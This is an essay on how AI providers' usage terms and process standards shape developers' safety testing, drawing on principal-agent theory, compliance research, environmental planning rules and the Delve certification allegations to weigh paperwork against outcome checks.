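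OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, so the replacement also depends partly on OpenAI's plans. But Promptfoo's tests are in a file the developer can store with its own code. The homework company should keep its prompts, replies and marks in ordinary files, whichever tool it uses.

The company can also avoid being surprised by a model's retirement by having its software check the shutdown date field in OpenAI's list of models every week. If notice came in June, it would make sense to switch in August, before students return, even though the old model would last until December.

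### What a two-person firm could leave out

Anthropic's guidance for developers applies its child-safety rules to platforms of any size. OpenAI is more flexible about methods. Its child-safety guide tells developers to start before they have every tool in place and says its recommendations are not "a universal standard of care".

A firm with two founders could save time on several steps.

| Full version | Cheaper version | Risk |
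|---|---|---|
| A teacher helps list the harms | The founders use OpenAI's six policies and their own ideas | They overlook harms that a teacher would expect, such as wrestlers fasting |
| 600 prompts | 200 prompts | At the same failure rates, the interval is roughly −0.7 to 4.7 points, too wide to show a rise |
| Two people mark shuffled replies | A model marks them, and one founder checks the failures and some of the passes | The founder is lenient, or the model misses the same failures each time |
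| Someone reviews alerts every day | A founder reviews them twice a week | A dangerous fault continues for several days |
| The team practices an incident | The founders only write the plan | They discover during an incident that the off switch doesn't work |

Running the smaller test is a poor way to save money, though it is the most tempting. Automated requests and marking are cheap, as the audit of custom chatbots showed, so most of the work in adding the extra 400 prompts is writing them and checking the results. A firm that can't manage 600 prompts should use most of those it has on the worst harms and accept that it won't detect a moderate rise in the others.

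The firm shouldn't skip the provider's terms, parental consent, the emergency reply, the off switch or saving the raw results. Most of these take a day or less, and the product may not be allowed without the first two.

Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* has a much shorter list of suggestions: using Claude to filter content, telling users they are talking to an AI, and having a qualified professional review sensitive information before consumers see it. A two-person firm could set up the first two in an afternoon, but it might never learn that its own instruction was making the model produce diet plans.

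Narrowing the product would save more than cutting the tests. If the helper covered only algebra and gave hints from an approved set, the founders could check every hint themselves, and a student who asked about dieting would get a fixed reply.

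## Do process standards reward paperwork over results?

The homework company could file all its records and still sell a helper that plans diets for teenagers. If its provider asked for a test report, the company would have one, but the provider would struggle to tell whether the 600 prompts in it were probing or easy.

Critics of process standards expect them to reward paperwork over results. When a rule rewards steps that outsiders can see, a company has reason to move effort from reducing harm to documenting those steps. The paperwork only wastes money if it is added to the safety work, but a new rule can make the product worse if the paperwork takes up the time of people who would otherwise look for dangerous answers from the model.

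### How rewarding one task can ruin another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom explained how this can happen even when nobody cheats. They discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

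In the model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker is willing to work up to a certain point for a fixed wage, and will split that time however the employer asks. A bonus for one task gives the worker a reason to favor that task over the others.

Suppose an engineer at the boiler company has 20 days for safety work. The engineer spends t days trying to make the assistant give dangerous advice and r days writing records. Records are useful because they let the company repeat old tests, but they prevent nothing if there are no tests to record:

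harm prevented = $2,000 × t × (1 + 0.1 × r)

| Days of testing | Days of record-keeping | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 15 | 5 | $45,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $40,000 |
| 0 | 20 | $0 |

On a fixed wage, the engineer will accept the best split, 15 days and 5. Suppose the provider rewards thorough records, and the company passes this on as a bonus of $50 for each day of record-keeping. Nobody can see how hard the engineer tests, so testing earns no bonus. If the engineer finds both tasks equally tiring, the engineer will spend all 20 days on records, and the harm prevented will fall to zero. A larger bonus might persuade the engineer to work 25 days, but all of them would be spent on records.

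Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this it is best to pay no bonus for the measurable task. They use the result to explain why home-remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the date but has trouble measuring attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to put less effort into detail.

The fall to zero depends on the assumption that the two tasks are equally tiring. In the more general version of the model, the worker shifts only some effort to the visible task. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the visible task can even increase effort on the invisible one. Unlike a rule that asks for a signed statement that testing took place, a rule that requires developers to save the model's raw replies encourages testing, because they must run some tests to get those replies.

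The advice to drop the bonus also assumes the worker will do a decent job without it. Many developers will, because they fear lawsuits or don't want to hurt their customers. But a start-up with no money to lose and no scruples would do neither task, so making it keep records would do no harm. Paperwork rules therefore do the most harm to developers who would have been careful anyway.

Another remedy in the 1991 model is to divide the work by how easily the employer can measure it. At the homework company, the operations manager could handle the forms, and a founder could look for new kinds of failure without having to meet a quota. This division is harder for a firm with two founders.

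### Compliance programs that only look effective

In the United States, a company can often reduce its liability for employees' misconduct by showing that it had an "effective" compliance program, with elements such as a code of conduct, training and a complaints procedure. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec objected in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a program, while courts have trouble judging afterwards whether it worked.

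A company that profits from breaking the rules can then buy a compliance program for legal protection without changing its conduct. Honest companies have to buy similar programs even if they don't need them, because not having one looks bad in court. Krawiec found that some lower courts treated an anti-harassment policy and a complaints procedure as enough on their own to show that an employer took reasonable care. Courts could make the same mistake with a safe harbor for developers who follow their provider's rules.

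Krawiec could find only three large studies of the kind of program that US sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred violations. In the most recent, Marie McKendall and two colleagues compared companies' programs with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. McKendall's team suspected that some companies had adopted the programs only for appearance. However, companies with past violations have more reason to adopt a program, which could produce the same pattern.

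The research on codes of conduct is weaker. A researcher who interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies found that the codes changed behavior only on "very rare occasions", but this finding relies on what the employees said about themselves. Together, the evidence suggests that a provider learns little from hearing that a developer has a compliance program, though it doesn't prove that such programs can't work.

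### Rules that make companies plan for their own risks

A more promising kind of process standard requires each company to study its own hazards. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines rules that require companies to identify and plan for risks but largely let them choose their own precautions. AWS's requirement to evaluate the risks of consequential decisions is similar.

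Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules are most useful when regulators can't easily measure results and companies differ too much for one precaution to suit them all. Both conditions held in the American meat industry. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to work out where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point and record what they did when they exceeded it. A provider's classifiers can likewise miss dangerous gas advice because it looks harmless, as contaminated meat did to inspectors.

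A planning rule can help by making a company look for hazards. Suppose a hazard review would cost the boiler company $2,000, and the company sees a one in ten chance of finding a gas fault that it would gain $10,000 by fixing. The expected gain is only $1,000, so the company skips the review. If a rule forces it to do the review and it finds the fault, it will fix the fault without further pressure.

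But some repairs cost a company more than they save it. Massachusetts has required large users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans since 1989, but doesn't require them to carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. That is encouraging, but the figure would include a plant that completed only its cheapest project.

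Forcing companies to carry out their plans creates a different problem. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company with a 10% chance of finding something that will save it $1 million, and a 10% chance of finding something that the government will force it to spend $2 million on. The review has an expected cost of $100,000, not counting the planning itself, so the company would rather not do it. If the review is mandatory, the company has reason to leave the expensive hazard out of its plan. Hazards that only an insider would notice are the easiest to leave out.

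Inspectors often can't tell whether a company does what its paperwork describes. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules began, most processors' plans still didn't comply.

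The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plant's food safety plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials at its two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review every plan. An AI provider would face the same difficulty if it asked for risk assessments. Reading 100,000 of them at half an hour each would take about 25 people a year, and few of them would know much about specialized subjects such as boilers.

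### What planning rules did to toxic releases

The best evidence that planning rules can improve results comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare how releases changed in states with and without the rules.

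*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research for the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that plants under planning rules reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. These findings suggest that planning rules do more than produce plans.

The planning rules may not have caused all of the cuts in releases, because the states chose whether to adopt them. In Massachusetts, people in one town blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukemia cases, and campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that industry negotiated the planning law to avoid such a law. Some plants there might have cut their releases anyway, to keep the campaigners from trying again.

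The figures also come from the plants' own reports. Suppose plants have to report a chemical only if they use at least 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000 could cut its use to 9,900 and stop reporting. The official total would fall by 2,000 pounds, though the plant's real releases had barely changed.

According to EPA, a companion study estimated that thresholds like this one could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The thresholds also distorted comparisons between plants. Sorting plants into four groups by reported releases could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

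The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to Bennear's result, because the companion study covers the whole decline in one state, while she measured the difference between plants with planning rules and plants without them. Federal reporting thresholds applied to both groups, so they would exaggerate that difference only if the planning rules gave plants more reason to drop below the thresholds.

Closer checking can make reported results look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported pollution releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, if a provider began checking developers' incident logs and the number of reported incidents doubled, the increase might only reflect more honest reporting.

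A chemical plant often saves money by wasting less of a chemical, so a review can pay for itself. The boiler company gets no such saving from better gas advice unless it expects a lawsuit or a sanction. Planning rules will therefore probably do less for AI products than they did for toxic releases, unless somebody checks what developers do with their plans. Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt the gains will be large or reliable enough for this approach to become the main one.

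### Certificates and the controls behind them

A large buyer can ask its suppliers for a certificate instead of reading plans itself. In 1999, Ford told its main parts suppliers that from 2003 they would have to meet ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to Coglianese and Nash, the requirement covered how suppliers managed their environmental work but set no pollution level for them to meet. An AI provider could make a similar demand of developers.

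Software companies already depend on security certificates to win large customers. A SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's opinion of how a company protects data, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies get these certificates faster.

In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the compliance vendor Delve of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using certification firms that approved whatever they received. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, says the accusations drew on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. It also says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering several certificates, far less than established auditors charge.

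Delve disputes the claims and says its reports resemble one another because they follow standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain identical wording, but not invented evidence, if there was any. Several customers, including the AI app builder Lovable, said they were moving to rivals. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

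Even if every allegation is true, the case can't show how many certified companies lack the controls they claim to have. But the incentives behind it are common. A start-up wants the certificate quickly to close a sale, and it chooses and pays the people who judge it. Missing controls may harm nobody until there is a breach. Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003 that private certifiers probably have reason to go easier on their clients than government inspectors would. AI safety certificates would have the same problem if developers could pick their own auditors.

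A step taken in good faith can also achieve little. For example, OpenAI's review of custom GPTs let through all 459 GPTs that researchers later found breaking its rules.

### Why results alone are a poor guide

Most products, including carelessly made ones, cause no serious harm in a given year. Even given this evidence, a provider that ignored procedures and judged developers only by the harm their products cause would therefore overlook many careless developers.

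Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one has a 5 in 1,000 chance. A provider that doesn't know which kind it is dealing with might start by giving each a 50% chance. After a year without an accident, it should still put the chance that the developer is careless at 49.9%. It would need more than 700 accident-free years to bring that down to 5%.

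Harm can also appear late or never be discovered. A student who learns incorrect chemistry from a homework helper may not find out until an exam the following year. An applicant whom a hiring tool ranks too low gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant. Coglianese and Lazer point out that meat plants take too little care partly because people can rarely trace contaminated food to one plant. AI products can be just as hard to trace. For example, there was confusion over which company's model FoloToy's bear used.

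Supporters of outcome standards reasonably reply that a provider doesn't have to wait for an explosion. It can ask the assistant 100 questions about gas and count the dangerous answers. OpenAI's move to an "outcomes-based approach" in 2022 similarly relied on monitoring what products did rather than counting accidents. Measuring outputs avoids most of the delay and the problem of having too few accidents to judge by.

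But somebody has to know which questions to test the model with. The boiler company's engineers know that customers sometimes describe a gas leak as "a funny smell near the cupboard", but a provider with thousands of kinds of customer doesn't. A duty to look for hazards produces these questions, and the search is worth doing because there is a limit on bad answers. If the provider drops the duty, it can test only for harms it has already thought of.

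### Combining procedures with results

The Department of Agriculture uses both process and results standards for meat. Plants have to write and follow a plan, and the department tests samples of their products against limits for Salmonella and E. coli. Coglianese and Lazer don't think the limits could replace the plans, because inspectors can take only a few samples and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back. A provider can test a chatbot in minutes, so it can rely more on results than a meat inspector can.

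#### Tests that the provider sets

OpenAI and Microsoft already set the tests for models that developers fine-tune on their services, but those tests cover general harms. A provider could also write 200 questions for apps that deal with gas appliances and another 200 for homework helpers, and use them to test the finished products. It would make sense to start with types of product that many developers sell, since those developers could share the cost of the questions.

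If a provider tests customized models with a set of questions, developers might prepare only for the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A developer who knew the provider's questions could do the same by storing a fixed answer to each. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the questions secret and replace some for every test.

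#### Unannounced checks of live products

A provider can also test the boiler app by opening it as a customer would and typing that there is a smell of gas. If the company's account is worth $1 million, the provider would have to catch one in five serious failures this way for the company's first round of testing to pay for itself.

US environmental officials can visit chemical plants without warning to see whether they follow their accident-prevention plans. How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking, according to Coglianese and Lazer. An occasional visit can confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration, but staff may clean the work surfaces only while an inspector is watching. Similarly, an occasional check can confirm that an app requires a login, but its developer may read complaints only when it expects to be checked. The provider has an advantage over plant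 inspectors, because it can send a complaint through the app and time the reply without the developer knowing who sent it.

These checks would catch faults that appear in ordinary use, but probably not those that appear only after an hour of conversation. The provider would also need a clause giving its testers access to products that charge a fee or serve only schools.

#### Reports that the provider reads only after a claim

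Microsoft asks a customer for the copyright test report only when the customer seeks protection against a claim. This takes Microsoft little work, since it reads a handful of reports instead of thousands. But a developer who never ran the test might be able to write a convincing report after a claim arises, especially now that a language model can draft one in a minute.

Providers could prevent backdating by asking for a fingerprint of the report at launch. The developer would hash the file, as it does with usernames to make safety identifiers, and send only the resulting code, so the provider would learn nothing about the product before a claim. After a claim, the developer would hand over the report, and the provider would check that it produced the same code. This would expose a report written after the accident, but not one the developer had made up before launch.

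#### Rerunning the developer's tests

AI providers can catch invented test results in a way that food inspectors can't. The developer's tests run on the provider's own computers, so the provider should be able to check its logs to see whether 600 prompts arrived on the day given in the report. Providers usually delete logs of ordinary traffic after about a month, so they would have to check soon after the test.

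The provider could also rerun some of the prompts. If a developer had invented 10% of its results, a random sample of 30 would include at least one invented result about 96% of the time. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single mismatch proves little, but several dangerous replies where the report lists safe ones would justify looking further.

To repeat a test fairly, the provider would need the complete request, including the system instruction and any passages the app copied in from the manuals. The developer would have to save the request, and a developer with zero data retention would have to agree to send it. The provider would also have to repeat the test before retiring the model.

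### Which clauses are easiest to satisfy on paper?

The current terms contain clauses of both kinds. A provider could make the checks in the last column, but the terms do not commit it to doing so.

| Clause | Cheapest way to appear compliant | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation for consequential decisions (AWS) | Write a general assessment when AWS asks | Ask what the developer changed because of it |
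| Documentation of an autonomous system (Microsoft) | Copy the product description | Compare the document with what the system does |
| Human review of high-stakes actions (OpenAI) | Approve everything within seconds | Look at how long reviews take and how often they change the outcome |
| Thorough, continuous testing (Microsoft) | Run several hundred easy prompts | Add prompts the developer hasn't seen |
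| A channel for complaints (Microsoft) | Add a form that nobody reads | Send a complaint |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Anthropic, Microsoft) | None that would fool a user | Open the app |
| Machinery that stops or holds a safe state when the connection drops (Anthropic) | None that would survive a trial | Disconnect it |

AWS's clause is probably the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone, because a fluent document looks much the same whether or not anyone thought about the product. A list of changes the developer made because of the evaluation would be better evidence. If the developer says it added an emergency notice, for example, anyone with the app can check that it is there.

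OpenAI's human review clause is nearly as easy to fake. Anthropic's is harder to fake in one respect, because a provider can confirm that a reviewer is licensed, but a licensed reviewer can still approve everything without reading it. If a reviewer never changes a ranking, the reviewer may be careless or the model may have been right. To find out, the provider or the employer could insert a few rankings with obvious mistakes and check whether the reviewer catches them.

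Compliance is hardest to fake when an outsider can test it. For example, when an app lets members of the public copy their own voices, Microsoft requires it to give each user a new script to read aloud and to block recordings made earlier. This makes it harder to copy someone else's voice from a video, and a tester can check the block by trying to upload an old recording. Users must also record a spoken consent statement, which Microsoft may compare with the other recordings to confirm that the voices match.

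The clauses that are easiest to check tend to cover narrow or visible risks. For example, a customer who knows that the boiler assistant is an AI may still follow its advice to relight the burner. Microsoft's requirement for thorough testing is the duty most likely to prevent that advice, but a developer can meet it on paper, without lying, by leaving the dangerous questions out of its tests.

Microsoft could close much of that gap by requiring developers to list the worst things their product could do and to show at least 20 tests of each. It could then add a few tests of its own. A developer could still leave the worst hazard off the list, but the omission would be obvious to anyone who knew the product, including a court.
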